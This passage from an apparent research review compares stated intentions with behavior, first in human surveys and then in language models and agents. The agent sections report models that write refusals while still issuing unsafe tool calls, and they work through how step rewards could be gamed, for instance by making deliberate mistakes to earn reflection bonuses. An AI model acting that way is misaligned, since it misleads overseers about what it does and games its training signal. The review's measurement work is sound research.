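Webb and Sheeran could have exaggerated the gap by selecting only studies in which the change in intentions was statistically significant. This made them more likely to include studies where chance had inflated that change, and they did not select on behavior in the same way. Still, treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behavior more (the correlation was 0.57), which would be surprising if intentions had no influence on behavior.

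Intentions had a weaker effect on behavior when more than about eleven weeks passed between the two measurements, when the behavior was habitual, and when people had little control over it. The wording of an intention can also affect whether people act on it. In a 2006 review of 94 tests, Gollwitzer and Sheeran found that "if-then" plans, which tie an action to a specific occasion ("if I finish breakfast, then I will take my pill"), improved goal attainment by 0.65 standard deviations on average.

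### Votes, church attendance and screen time

People should find it easier to report their past behavior accurately, since they only have to remember it. Researchers check these reports against records. Ansolabehere and Hersh (2012), in *Validation*, had a commercial data firm match a large online survey from the 2008 US presidential election to official voter files. In the survey, 84.3% of respondents said they had voted, while the files confirmed a vote for 68.5%.

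Out of every 1,000 respondents, about 685 had voted, and nearly all of them said so. Of the 315 who had not voted, 52%, or about 164, claimed that they had. A "yes" was therefore right about 81% of the time, only a modest improvement on the 68.5% accuracy of assuming that everyone had voted. A "no", the less flattering answer, was right about 96% of the time, which made it much stronger evidence than a "yes".

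The errors also distorted comparisons between voters and nonvoters. Nonvoters who claimed to have voted tended to be educated, well-off and interested in politics, much like real voters. Respondents who said they had voted were 22 percentage points more likely to have a bachelor's degree than those who said they had not. When Ansolabehere and Hersh used official records instead, the difference was only 10 points. In the self-reports, men also appeared to have voted at higher rates than women, when the opposite was true.

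Ansolabehere and Hersh considered several other explanations. Forgetting should make voters and nonvoters err about equally often, but almost no voters denied voting, and 98% of the interviews took place within two weeks of the election. A more serious possibility was that, as Berent, Krosnick and Lupia had argued, faulty records and failed matches make truthful voters look like liars. But about 94% of survey answers matched the files on party (among registered Democrats and Republicans) and on race (among Black and white voters), and the same kinds of people overreported voting in counties with good records and in counties with bad ones.

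Surveys can overestimate turnout for reasons other than false answers. PoliSciData summarizes a validation of face-to-face interviews from the 2012 American National Election Study, which overestimated turnout by at least 13 percentage points. False claims of having voted accounted for 6 of these points. Another 4 arose because nonvoters were less likely to take part, and the remaining 3 because the survey prompted some respondents to vote.

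In the early 1990s, about 40% of Americans told pollsters that they had attended church or synagogue in the past week. In 1993, Hadaway, Marler and Chaves compared poll answers with attendance counts from Protestant churches in one Ohio county and from 18 Catholic dioceses. Hadaway and Marler (1998), in *Did You Really Go To Church This Week?*, report that the counts implied attendance of 20% for Protestants, against 40% in polls, and 28% for Catholics, against 50%. The researchers later counted people themselves at 38 masses in the Ohio county. They estimated that 24% of Catholics attended in an average week, while 51% said they had.

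Smith (1996), in *A Review of Church Attendance Measures*, agreed that people overreport attendance but thought the headcounts exaggerated the problem. Headcounts can miss weekday services, and counters have trouble separating adults from children. Some respondents also took "attend religious services" to include choir practice or Bible study, so their answers were true in a broader sense than the researchers intended. Smith tried asking about services in a list that also included doctor visits, restaurant meals and films. When he counted only worship services, his best estimate of attendance was 28%, against 37% with the standard question. The standard figure was therefore about a third too high by his estimate, and nearly double the true figure according to the headcounts.

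Phone location data show that fewer people attend religious services weekly than say they do, though the size of the gap is uncertain. Pope (2024), in *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, tracked more than two million phones and found that 5% of people attended weekly, compared with about 22% who say so in surveys. Chicago Booth explains that "weekly" meant attending at least 75% of the time. The gap was smaller for attending at least monthly, with 21% in the phone data and 30% in surveys. Pope (2024) acknowledges in *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance* that the true rate is hard to estimate because some people leave their phones at home.

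The gap between what people report and what they do can also grow over time. In the San Francisco archdiocese, attendance at mass fell from 205,000 in 1961 to 107,000 about 35 years later. Surveys in 1972 and 1996 found a stable Catholic population and a stable share of Catholics who said they attended, so anyone who relied on the surveys would have missed the decline.

People both overestimate and underestimate how much they use phones and other digital media. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use*, found an average correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use, so one accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other. In 49 comparisons of average use, only three self-reported averages came within 5% of the logged average. Of the rest, 23 were too high and 23 too low. Parry and colleagues point out that people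 use media in many short bursts, often while doing something else, which makes the total hard to remember. The logs also contain errors, and some count apps running in the background as active use.

### Approval, imaginary money and a fake lie detector

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that other people would approve of. It explains why people overreport voting but not their party or race, and why they underreport illegal drug use. People can show this bias without deliberately lying. Hadaway and Marler found that most people who wrongly said they had been to church that week normally went every week, while those who rarely went usually admitted they hadn't gone. One active churchgoer told them she would answer "yes" even after missing a week, because "no" would misrepresent the kind of person she was.

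Statements about what people would do have a related problem. Economists use *stated-preference* surveys to ask how much people would pay for things without a market price, such as a cleaner river. *Hypothetical bias* is the difference between these answers and what people pay when the money is real. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) pooled 28 studies that measured both and found that hypothetical amounts were typically about 1.35 times as high, though the ratio was much larger in some studies. Respondents don't have to pay the amount they state, and a high answer may help bring about something they want. Linn's first question to the women in his study was also hypothetical.

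If people shade their answers because nobody can check them, they should answer more honestly when they expect a check. Jones and Sigall (1971) proposed a way to create that expectation, called the *bogus pipeline*. They attached participants to an impressive machine, convinced them, falsely, that it could read their true attitudes from tiny muscle responses, and asked them to predict its readings. In studies that used the technique, people tended to admit to more socially undesirable attitudes and behavior.

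In a survey on the 2010 US elections, Hanmer, Banks and White used a similar method with a real check. They told some respondents that public records would show whether they had voted, and this reduced false claims of voting. Like the random audits in the previous section, the warning makes a false answer riskier. But it can only correct errors that people know they are making, so someone who sincerely misjudges their screen time would give the same answer with or without a warning.

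### Testing whether a measure tracks its object

Psychologists use standard *validity checks* to test whether a measure tracks what it is supposed to measure. The most direct is *criterion validity*, the agreement between a measure and an outcome that researchers accept as the standard, such as official voting records. When no such standard exists, they can check *convergent validity*, whether different methods of measuring the same thing agree. They also need *discriminant validity*, which means that measures of different things do not agree too closely. If they do, a questionnaire may mainly reflect respondents' habit of giving high numbers.

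Campbell and Fiske (1959) combined the last two checks in a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. The example below measures walking and phone use, each with a questionnaire and a device log. The 0.38 is Parry and colleagues' figure for digital media, and the other numbers are invented. The figures in parentheses are *reliabilities*, or how closely a measure's results agree when researchers repeat it.

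| | Walking, asked | Phone use, asked | Walking, logged | Phone use, logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, asked | (0.80) | | | |
| Phone use, asked | 0.45 | (0.75) | | |
| Walking, logged | 0.40 | 0.10 | (0.90) | |
| Phone use, logged | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.15 | (0.90) |

Reported walking correlates at 0.40 with logged walking, and reported phone use correlates at 0.38 with logged phone use. Reports of one activity correlate with logs of the other at only 0.05 and 0.10, so the questionnaire does contain information about each activity. But the two reports correlate at 0.45 with each other, while the two logs correlate at only 0.15. Much of the correlation between the reports therefore seems to come from the questionnaire itself. A researcher who saw only the questionnaire might conclude that people who walk more also spend much more time on their phones.

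Reliability also limits how strong a correlation can be. If random errors affect two measures independently, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Under the *attenuation formula*, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, the expected correlation between two measures is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose a questionnaire about intentions to exercise has a reliability of 0.80, and a record of whether the person exercised on one particular day has a reliability of 0.40. The square root of 0.80 × 0.40 is about 0.57, so a researcher could expect a correlation no higher than that even if intentions determined exercise perfectly. A true correlation of 0.60 would show up as 0.34, not far above the level that made Wicker pessimistic.

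Measuring behavior over more days raises the limit. If each day is an equally good measure and the errors are independent, the average of seven days has a reliability of about 0.82, and the limit rises from 0.57 to 0.81. This is one reason general attitudes predict patterns of behavior better than single acts.

Unreliability doesn't explain every gap. With the reliabilities in the table, correcting the phone-use correlation of 0.38 from Parry and colleagues would raise it only to about 0.46. The formula also assumes that errors are random, but educated nonvoters are more likely than other nonvoters to claim they voted. Systematic errors like this can strengthen a correlation as well as weaken it.

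### Is talk cheap?

In *Talk Is Cheap* (2014), the sociologists Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan argued that their field relies too much on what people say. They used the term *attitudinal fallacy* for the error of inferring how people act in real situations from what they say. In their view, behavior depends heavily on the situation and the other people in it, so researchers who want to explain behavior should observe it directly, as ethnographers do.

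Stephen Vaisey replied the same year that the attitudinal fallacy is itself a fallacy. Survey answers often predict later behavior, though imperfectly, which is a reason to combine methods. Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler, also in 2014, defended interviews because they can reveal how people understand themselves and what they hope for, which an observer may not be able to see. Observation also has limits, since an ethnographer sees only some places and moments.

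The record checks support Jerolmack and Khan's warning against taking people's reports of behavior that makes them look good at face value, while the studies of intentions support Vaisey's claim that statements carry real information about later behavior. In *Attitudes and behavior*, a 1976 review, Schuman and Johnson had already concluded that the relation between attitudes and behavior was strong enough to matter but too weak for attitudes to serve as "mechanical substitutes for behavioral measures".

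Behavioral measures can also be the weaker part of the comparison. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) asked why questionnaires about traits such as self-control correlate so weakly with laboratory tasks meant to measure the same traits. One reason is that many of the tasks don't measure individuals reliably. Experimenters designed them to produce the same effect in almost everyone, so the results show little stable difference between people. The tasks also record how people perform in a few structured minutes, often when trying their best, whereas people answering a questionnaire describe how they usually behave. A low correlation alone doesn't establish whether the statement is inaccurate, the task is unreliable or the two measure different things.

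Answering a survey question has little effect on how a person will answer next time, whereas rewarding a model for its labels changes the policy that produces both its labels and its conduct. A developer therefore can't use the size of the gap between people's statements and their behavior to predict how large the gap will be in a model, or whether it will stay the same during training.

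## How far trained models do what they declare

Researchers have also compared labels with conduct in trained language models. None of them added a label reward, so their results show how large the gap between labels and conduct is before a developer starts training on labels. The gap is close to zero when a model names its next move and makes it immediately, but much larger when a model writes a plan for a whole task or describes its own character.

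### Declared plans and the log of actions

Oota and colleagues tested how often agents carry out plans they have just written. They ran three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores), Mind2Web and WebArena (website tasks), and SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs). For each task, the model declared a planning mode (predefined, sequential, hierarchical or search) and wrote a plan. The plan then went into the prompt of an ordinary agent loop, where the model repeatedly reasons, takes one action and reads the result, with nothing forcing it to follow the plan.

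A program compared each plan with the log of actions. It counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out every step that named an action, in the declared order, with any number of other actions in between. An agent that planned to find a mug, wash it and put it on the countertop could look into the fridge along the way, but it could not put the mug down before washing it. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent kept its plan.

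| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena | 68% | 42% | 61% |

Oota and colleagues call this mismatch the *Plan Declaration–Execution Gap*. Their summary range for the first three benchmarks, 22–45%, omits Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench. They attribute the higher WebArena figures to shorter plans, but they report that plans there averaged five to seven steps, about as many as on the other benchmarks. Even among plans of six or seven steps, agents kept 40–64% on WebArena and only 5–21% on ALFWorld, so something other than length must make web plans easier to keep.

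Within each benchmark, agents kept longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of this drop is expected because longer plans have more steps to get right. If DeepSeek-V4 had an 80% chance of carrying out each step, independently of the others, it would keep about 37% of the four- and five-step plans and 23% of the six- and seven-step plans, close to the 37% and 21% observed. Gemma's rate fell from 50% to 5%, much further than the 36% that the same calculation predicts for its six- and seven-step plans. Longer plans may also be more common on harder tasks.

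These figures are approximate, because it is often unclear whether an agent followed its plan. When two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, their agreement with the program was 0.31 and 0.34, and their agreement with each other was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Leaving a plan can also be the right choice, since the agent writes it before opening any cabinets.

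Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied a related case in which the developer supplies the plan. They analyzed 21,120 runs of a programming agent. In most runs, the agent had instructions to explore the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch, or to follow a variation on this plan. Their score gives partial credit when phases are missing, extra or misplaced. An agent that reproduces the bug before exploring the code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores 0.91 out of 1, whereas the check by Oota and colleagues would count the whole plan as broken.

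Compliance with the plan varied by model and was higher in runs that fixed the bug. It fell by an average of 13% on a harder benchmark. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved success, which suggests that agents partly lose track of a plan as other text accumulates. But agents performed worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

### Making the declared mode binding

Oota and colleagues also had a program enforce the model's declared mode by sending the task to a control loop built for that mode. The hierarchical loop, for example, hands out the subgoals one by one. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of tasks when the plan was only part of the prompt, and 72% when its declaration selected the loop.

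The paper's headline result is a larger rise, from 48% to 92%, but that comes from ignoring the model's declaration and using search for every task. Search tries several plans, but the extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. When the ordinary loop also got three attempts, with the same judge choosing among them, search still did better on ALFWorld by 12 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model.

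The declarations contained little information about what a task required. Oota and colleagues randomly reshuffled each model's choices among the tasks and found that the reshuffled modes would have worked about as well. DeepSeek-V4's gain on ALFWorld therefore came from the control loops and from how often it chose each mode overall, with no sign that it matched modes to tasks. On WebArena, letting its declaration select the loop brought no gain (46%, against 47% with the plan in the prompt). Examples of tasks paired with suitable modes helped in some cases, most of all on ALFWorld, where they raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 66% to 81% in a version with extended reasoning.

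Enforcement guarantees the order of the steps, but the agent can still run out of actions. Hierarchical plans on ALFWorld had 10 to 13 steps on average, and agents completed only 30–41% of the plans.

Plans that a judge rated highly were hardly more likely to succeed. The judge scored ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 for how well they suited the task, and the correlation between these scores and success never exceeded 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's plans for the ordinary loop averaged 2.84 and led to success 48% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Many of the average scores were close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a correlation. Still, a developer who rewarded plans for scoring well with this judge would, at least at first, be rewarding something almost unrelated to finishing tasks.

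### One poker decision at a time

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) reports very different results from language models playing Texas Hold'em poker against copies of themselves. In one condition, the model reasoned, wrote its decision (fold, check, call or raise) on a separate line, and then gave its move in a format that the game could read. The decision line served as an advance label for the model's conduct, which was the move.

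The declared decision and the action disagreed in 0.3% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.0% for DeepSeek-v4-pro. When Wang ignored the decision line and used a program to infer the decision from phrases in the reasoning, the apparent rates rose to 26%, 22% and 33%, respectively. The models often mentioned a move before rejecting it, and the program counted the rejected move as the decision. A poor method of identifying declared decisions can therefore make models appear to contradict them more often than they do.

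The errors arose earlier, between the reasoning and the decision. To find them, Wang compared decisions with a simple rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. *Equity* is the player's estimated chance of winning, and *pot odds* are the cost of calling divided by the pot after the call. If calling costs 10 chips and the pot holds 15, the pot odds are 10 / 25 = 0.40, so a call breaks even at a 40% chance of winning.

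Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 write out its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision in poker hands. Its moves matched the reference in 61% of 791 decisions. In 65% of the errors that Wang could interpret, the model had reasonable numbers and the correct rule but drew the wrong conclusion. Another 19% came from bad estimates of equity, and the rest were close decisions. In one hand, the model put its equity at 0.42 and the threshold for raising at 0.30, judged that 0.42 was not significantly higher, and called.

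In 97% of these misapplications, the rule called for a raise and the model chose something more passive, whereas mistakes in arithmetic should go in both directions. Some of this caution might be sensible poker, since the rule doesn't account for how opponents behave, but it still contradicts what the model had just written. Wang ran this analysis on only one model, and asking for so much written work may have changed how the model played.

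The poker results are compatible with the broken plans on ALFWorld because a decision line covers only a single move, which the model makes immediately, before any new information arrives. By the time it writes that line, the model has usually settled on the move. In Okcu and colleagues' grid world, the model's favored move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, and by the end it matched the actual move every time. A decision line written this late can be almost perfectly accurate without affecting the move.

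A plan covers moves that the agent has not yet considered in detail. After each action, the agent reads the result and reasons again before choosing its next move, which can depart from the plan. The strict order check widens the measured gap but doesn't fully explain it. An agent that matched its label 98% of the time at each step would still follow 89% of six-step plans in full.

A declaration can also be too general to predict anything. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, models from the GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek families expressed strong or absolute commitment to their rules in every run.

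That paper (2026) reports that under pressure the models still broke the rules in 6.2%, 2.9% and 5.5% of runs respectively. Because the pledge was the same each time, it could not be used to predict which runs would break the rules.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

A stated confidence should affect whether a model answers at all, at least when mistakes are costly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with a method they call RiskEval. The prompt tells the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and declining to answer earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering earns on average

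c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ

This is at least zero when c + cλ ≥ λ, or

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of λ = 1, the model should answer if it is at least 50% confident. With λ = 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A model that is 80% confident should then decline, because answering would earn an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points. With λ = 100, it needs to be 99% confident.

Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 for ten models released in 2025. The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence also barely changed, which is correct because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

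The researchers then had a program apply the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini averaged 67% confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, only 26% of its decisions to answer or decline agreed with the threshold. Its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 when the program made the decisions. The scores of all ten models rose, by between 0.31 and 0.69.

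Much of this gain came from answering less often, so it is weaker evidence of the quality of the confidence scores than it might seem. Even with the program's help, every model scored below zero on these questions, so a program that ignored confidence and always declined would have done better. The models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 47 to 85 percentage points.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) seems at first to contradict the RiskEval result. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence without knowing what would come next. Each model later saw its answer again, without its confidence score, and chose whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The models did decline, in 4% to 83% of cases depending on the model and questions, and more often when their answer was wrong.

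Kumaran measured how well confidence separated the answers a model gave from those it withheld, and correct answers from incorrect ones. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the first group in each comparison had higher confidence than one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Across all the comparisons, AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for predicting whether a model gave an answer than for predicting whether the answer was correct.

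Part of this difference could arise simply because a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence. Its confidence would then predict the decision perfectly, even if it were only a rough guide to correctness. To test for this, Kumaran used the probabilities that four of the models had assigned to the answer options, which predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. He removed the part of the stated confidence that these probabilities could explain. What remained still predicted the decision (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to include something like a willingness to commit to an answer, separate from the evidence that it is right. The test depends on how fully the probabilities capture that evidence, and they capture it less well in models that reason at length.

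The later step didn't show the confidence score, so the score itself can't have caused the decision. Kumaran infers that the score and the decision come from a shared internal state. A simple classifier that read Gemma 4's internal activity just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.66 for correctness. A steering experiment gave some causal support.

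Confidence can predict which answers a model withholds even if the model ignores the penalty. Suppose a model declines whenever its confidence is below 30% and answers otherwise, whatever the penalty. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, but at a penalty of 10, it still answers when it is 60% confident and loses an average of 3.4 points each time. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a way to measure the threshold separately, by fitting a curve for how the chance of declining depends on confidence and finding the point where the model is equally likely to answer or decline. Kumaran's results concern how closely decisions follow confidence, while RiskEval tests whether the threshold moves when the stakes change.

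### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent acts by writing *tool calls*, which are structured commands that another program executes, such as an instruction to delete a record. If a response contains both the text "I can't do that" and a tool call, the text is a label and the tool call is conduct.

*When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) found that agents built on several leading models sometimes wrote a refusal while still proposing the unsafe action. Blocking the action did not always stop the agent from proposing it. An agent with no harmful actions on record may therefore have been stopped by the blocking software rather than by its own restraint. *Mind the GAP* (2026) also reports refusals in text alongside forbidden tool calls in all six models it covers.

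A model can also refuse a request in chat but carry it out when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares the two settings using 2,304 prompts and five models. In some cases, a model with tools carried out as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. These were separate responses to different prompts, and the presence of tools may have changed how the model interpreted the request. Even so, a developer who tests only the chat version would miss the mismatch. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between judgment and choice, where three models preferred actions they had correctly judged should be blocked.

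In contrast to these findings, the poker players' words and moves almost always agreed. One possible reason is that nothing in a poker game favors one decision line over another, while developers have trained models heavily to refuse harmful requests in text. If that training had less effect on tool calls, a model could learn to write a refusal but still make the harmful call. None of these studies tested that explanation by training a model.

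### Self-descriptions within and across conversations

Earlier studies found that models' answers to personality questionnaires barely predicted their behavior. Many of these studies used the Big Five, a standard set of broad traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) that predicts specific acts poorly even in people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore also wrote questions about a specific act in a specific setting, based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. For example, a Big Five question might be whether the model sees itself as cautious, while the matching planned-behavior question is whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game.

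The researchers gave 11 models four tasks. A card game measured risk-taking, and a test modeled on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments measured *sycophancy*, or going along with others' views. The honesty task measured how a model states and revises its confidence, and a word-association task measured implicit bias. The researchers tested each model under about 54 variations in settings and instructions and calculated whether its self-reports and its behavior varied together.

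When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between them across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty was 0.40, within the range found in people. Big Five scores had correlations of at most 0.07 with behavior on these tasks. The table shows the results for separate conversations.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
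| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The negative figures for implicit bias mean that a model gave more stereotyped responses in the variations where it stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a mismatch on this task because people who try hard to suppress bias can show a similar pattern. Including the task lowers the overall same-conversation average from 0.40 to 0.25.

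The averages also hide large differences between models. Within a single conversation, the correlation ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations.

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's self-report might agree with its behavior. One is a *common cause*, where something stable in the model, such as a tendency learned in training, shapes both. Self-report and behavior should then agree even in separate conversations. The other is *priming*, where the questionnaire remains in the context and influences what the model does next. Agreement caused by priming should disappear when the questionnaire is removed from the context.

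Sycophancy fits the second explanation. The models' self-reports correlated fairly well between the two setups (0.59), but their behavior did not (−0.02). Removing the questionnaire from the conversation changed the behavior. It is less clear which part of the questionnaire mattered, because a fresh conversation omits both the questions and the model's answers. With the questionnaire present, the model may have followed its own stated intention or taken the questions as a hint about how to behave.

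For implicit bias, behavior was almost identical in the two setups (0.98), which suggests a common cause, but one that moves self-reports and behavior in opposite directions. Results for honesty were also fairly good, but the behavior in that task consists of stated confidence, so the study's strongest positive result partly compares one kind of statement with another.

Giving the models a character to play did not restore the agreement between their self-reports and their behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues tried 30 personas, which made self-reports more consistent across conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But no additional model reached a clearly positive correlation, and for honesty the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A developer who looked only at the questionnaires would have thought that the personas had made the models' characters more stable.

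There is a similar gap between the values models report and the advice they give. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire items into about 2,300 situations in which a user asks what to do. Across 25 models, self-reported values predicted the advice poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option.

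### When other models do the rating

Even specific questions might fail if they describe people better than they describe chatbots. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers formed five consistent groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

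Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to ordinary user prompts. Human raters, 151 in all, scored a sample of 300, and three language models scored the full set, although none scored responses from its own developer's models. The human raters and the language models agreed reasonably well, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings and 0.13 with the language models' ratings.

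Inconsistent human ratings can't account for most of this gap. People's ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five, at 0.62, yet they correlated with self-reported guardedness at −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as much more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with so few models even that could be due to chance. Self-reported verbosity also correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a response.

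Self-reports of responsiveness, which covers adapting to users and engaging with their requests, correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference remained after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The judges and the models under test may have learned a similar idea of what a good assistant looks like. A developer who used only model judges might then conclude that the self-reports were accurate.

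The evidence for this is suggestive at best. It appeared for one of the five traits, with p = 0.04 without correcting for the number of traits. If a single underlying quality explained all three sets of scores, self-reports and human ratings should correlate at about 0.3 or more. The observed correlation was 0.18, but with only 25 models, the difference could be due to chance.

Contreras compared different models, while Kocielnik and colleagues compared the same model under different conditions. A questionnaire could fail to rank models by their caution and still track changes in a single model's caution. But Contreras also collected self-reports and behavior in separate conversations, a setup in which Kocielnik and colleagues found little agreement between the two for most models.

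### Before and after a label reward

These measurements don't show what would happen if training rewarded the labels. The poker models' actions matched their decision lines almost perfectly, but nothing in their training rewarded a mismatch. A model could start with the same inconsistency rate of below 2% and still learn to write "raise" for a reward and then fold.

The effect of rewarding a model's questionnaire answers could depend on why those answers agree with its behavior. If a questionnaire reduces sycophancy only while it remains in the conversation, rewarding better answers might improve behavior there and leave other conversations unchanged. If a common cause produces both the answers and the behavior, training might change that cause or only the answers. Kocielnik and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities, because they varied the models' settings and instructions but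 not their weights.

The results also don't show how the existing gaps arose. Contreras suggests that training after the initial phase may teach models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behavior match. To test that, researchers would have to measure a model before and after such training, and compare it with a copy trained the same way but without the part about self-description. *Mind the GAP* cites an earlier study that trained models on only what they say or only what they do, and found that training one had little effect on the other.

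## Training experiments that reward step tags and plans

The poker players and household agents in the previous section earned no training reward for their decision lines or plans. Zhang and colleagues added such a reward in RLVMR (reinforcement learning with verifiable meta-reasoning rewards). Their agent tags its steps with labels such as planning, exploration and reflection, and a program uses fixed rules to reward tagged actions that help solve the problem. Training combines these step rewards with a reward for finishing the task.

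The agent, which used a model with seven billion parameters, completed 83.6% of tasks in the hardest test on unseen tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found that it took fewer redundant actions and recovered better from errors. All three results measure what the agent did, so the improvement was not limited to its tags.

The tags' contribution is harder to determine. A program that rewards the tag "explore" only when the agent opens an unsearched cabinet could reward that action without asking for a tag. If an agent trained that way did equally well, the improvement would come from checking what the agent does, and the tag would be unnecessary.

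### Exploring, planning and recovering from mistakes

The behavior a step reward encourages depends on the rule for granting it. Suppose the household agent earns a reward of 1 for putting a clean mug on the countertop, and 0.2 for each "explore" tag if its next command opens a place it has not yet searched. A false tag earns nothing, so the 0.2 comes close to rewarding the search itself.

The agent can still search needlessly to collect bonuses, but the number of cabinets limits the waste. A looser rule that accepted any new description of the room would remove that limit, because the agent could carry the mug from shelf to shelf and earn a bonus each time. Counting repeated commands would miss both kinds of waste.

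Planning is harder to check, and one simple rule rewards the planning tag whenever the attempt succeeds. Suppose the agent finishes 60% of tasks without a plan, and a success earns 1 without a plan or 1.2 with one. Any text under the tag, even "I will now plan", then raises the average reward from 0.60 to 0.72. A plan that raises the success rate to 70% earns 0.84, so the rule favors useful plans over filler, but the reward for finishing the task already did that. The bonus mostly adds a reward for having a plan of any quality, and even a plan that lowers the success rate to 51% earns slightly more than no plan.

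When every attempt in a group succeeds, GRPO reinforces the tagged ones, regardless of the plan's content. The rule also doesn't check whether the agent carried out its plan, and the agents Oota and colleagues tested on ALFWorld usually didn't. Requiring the agent to complete its plan would add that check but encourage shorter plans.

A rule for reflection might reward the "reflect" tag when it follows a failed command and the next command works. The easiest way to earn this reward is to make a simple mistake on purpose. For example, the agent could try to open the countertop, write "reflect", and then open a cabinet. Its rate of recovery from errors would rise, so that rate is informative only alongside the number of errors.

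### The same checks with different weights

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, tested how much results depend on the way training combines such step scores with task success. They used RLVMR's scheme, in which the agent tags each action and a rule-based check scores the step. They averaged the step scores over the first, middle and last third of each attempt. These three averages and task success gave them four numbers from which to build a reward.

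The simplest reward was the average of the four scores. If each step scores 0 or 1, an attempt that fails the task but passes every step check gets 0.75, while one that succeeds without passing any check gets 0.25. Averaging does remove the incentive to add extra tags, because ten passing steps get no more reward than two.

The table shows the share of tasks completed by agents built on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model than the one that scored 83.6%. ScienceWorld is a text environment with elementary-school science tasks. The figures for RLVMR and GiGPO come from Zhang and colleagues. GiGPO refines GRPO by assigning credit to individual steps, but it doesn't reward tags.

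| Training reward or method | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new objects and wording | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, new task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 76.6% | 71.1% | 29.7% | 10.9% |
| Plain average with step scores | 88.1% | 85.4% | 30.5% | 18.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 83.2% | 48.0% | 4.7% |
| RLVMR | 89.1% | 87.9% | 56.3% | 26.5% |
| Formula found by search | 91.0% | 89.1% | 65.0% | 30.1% |

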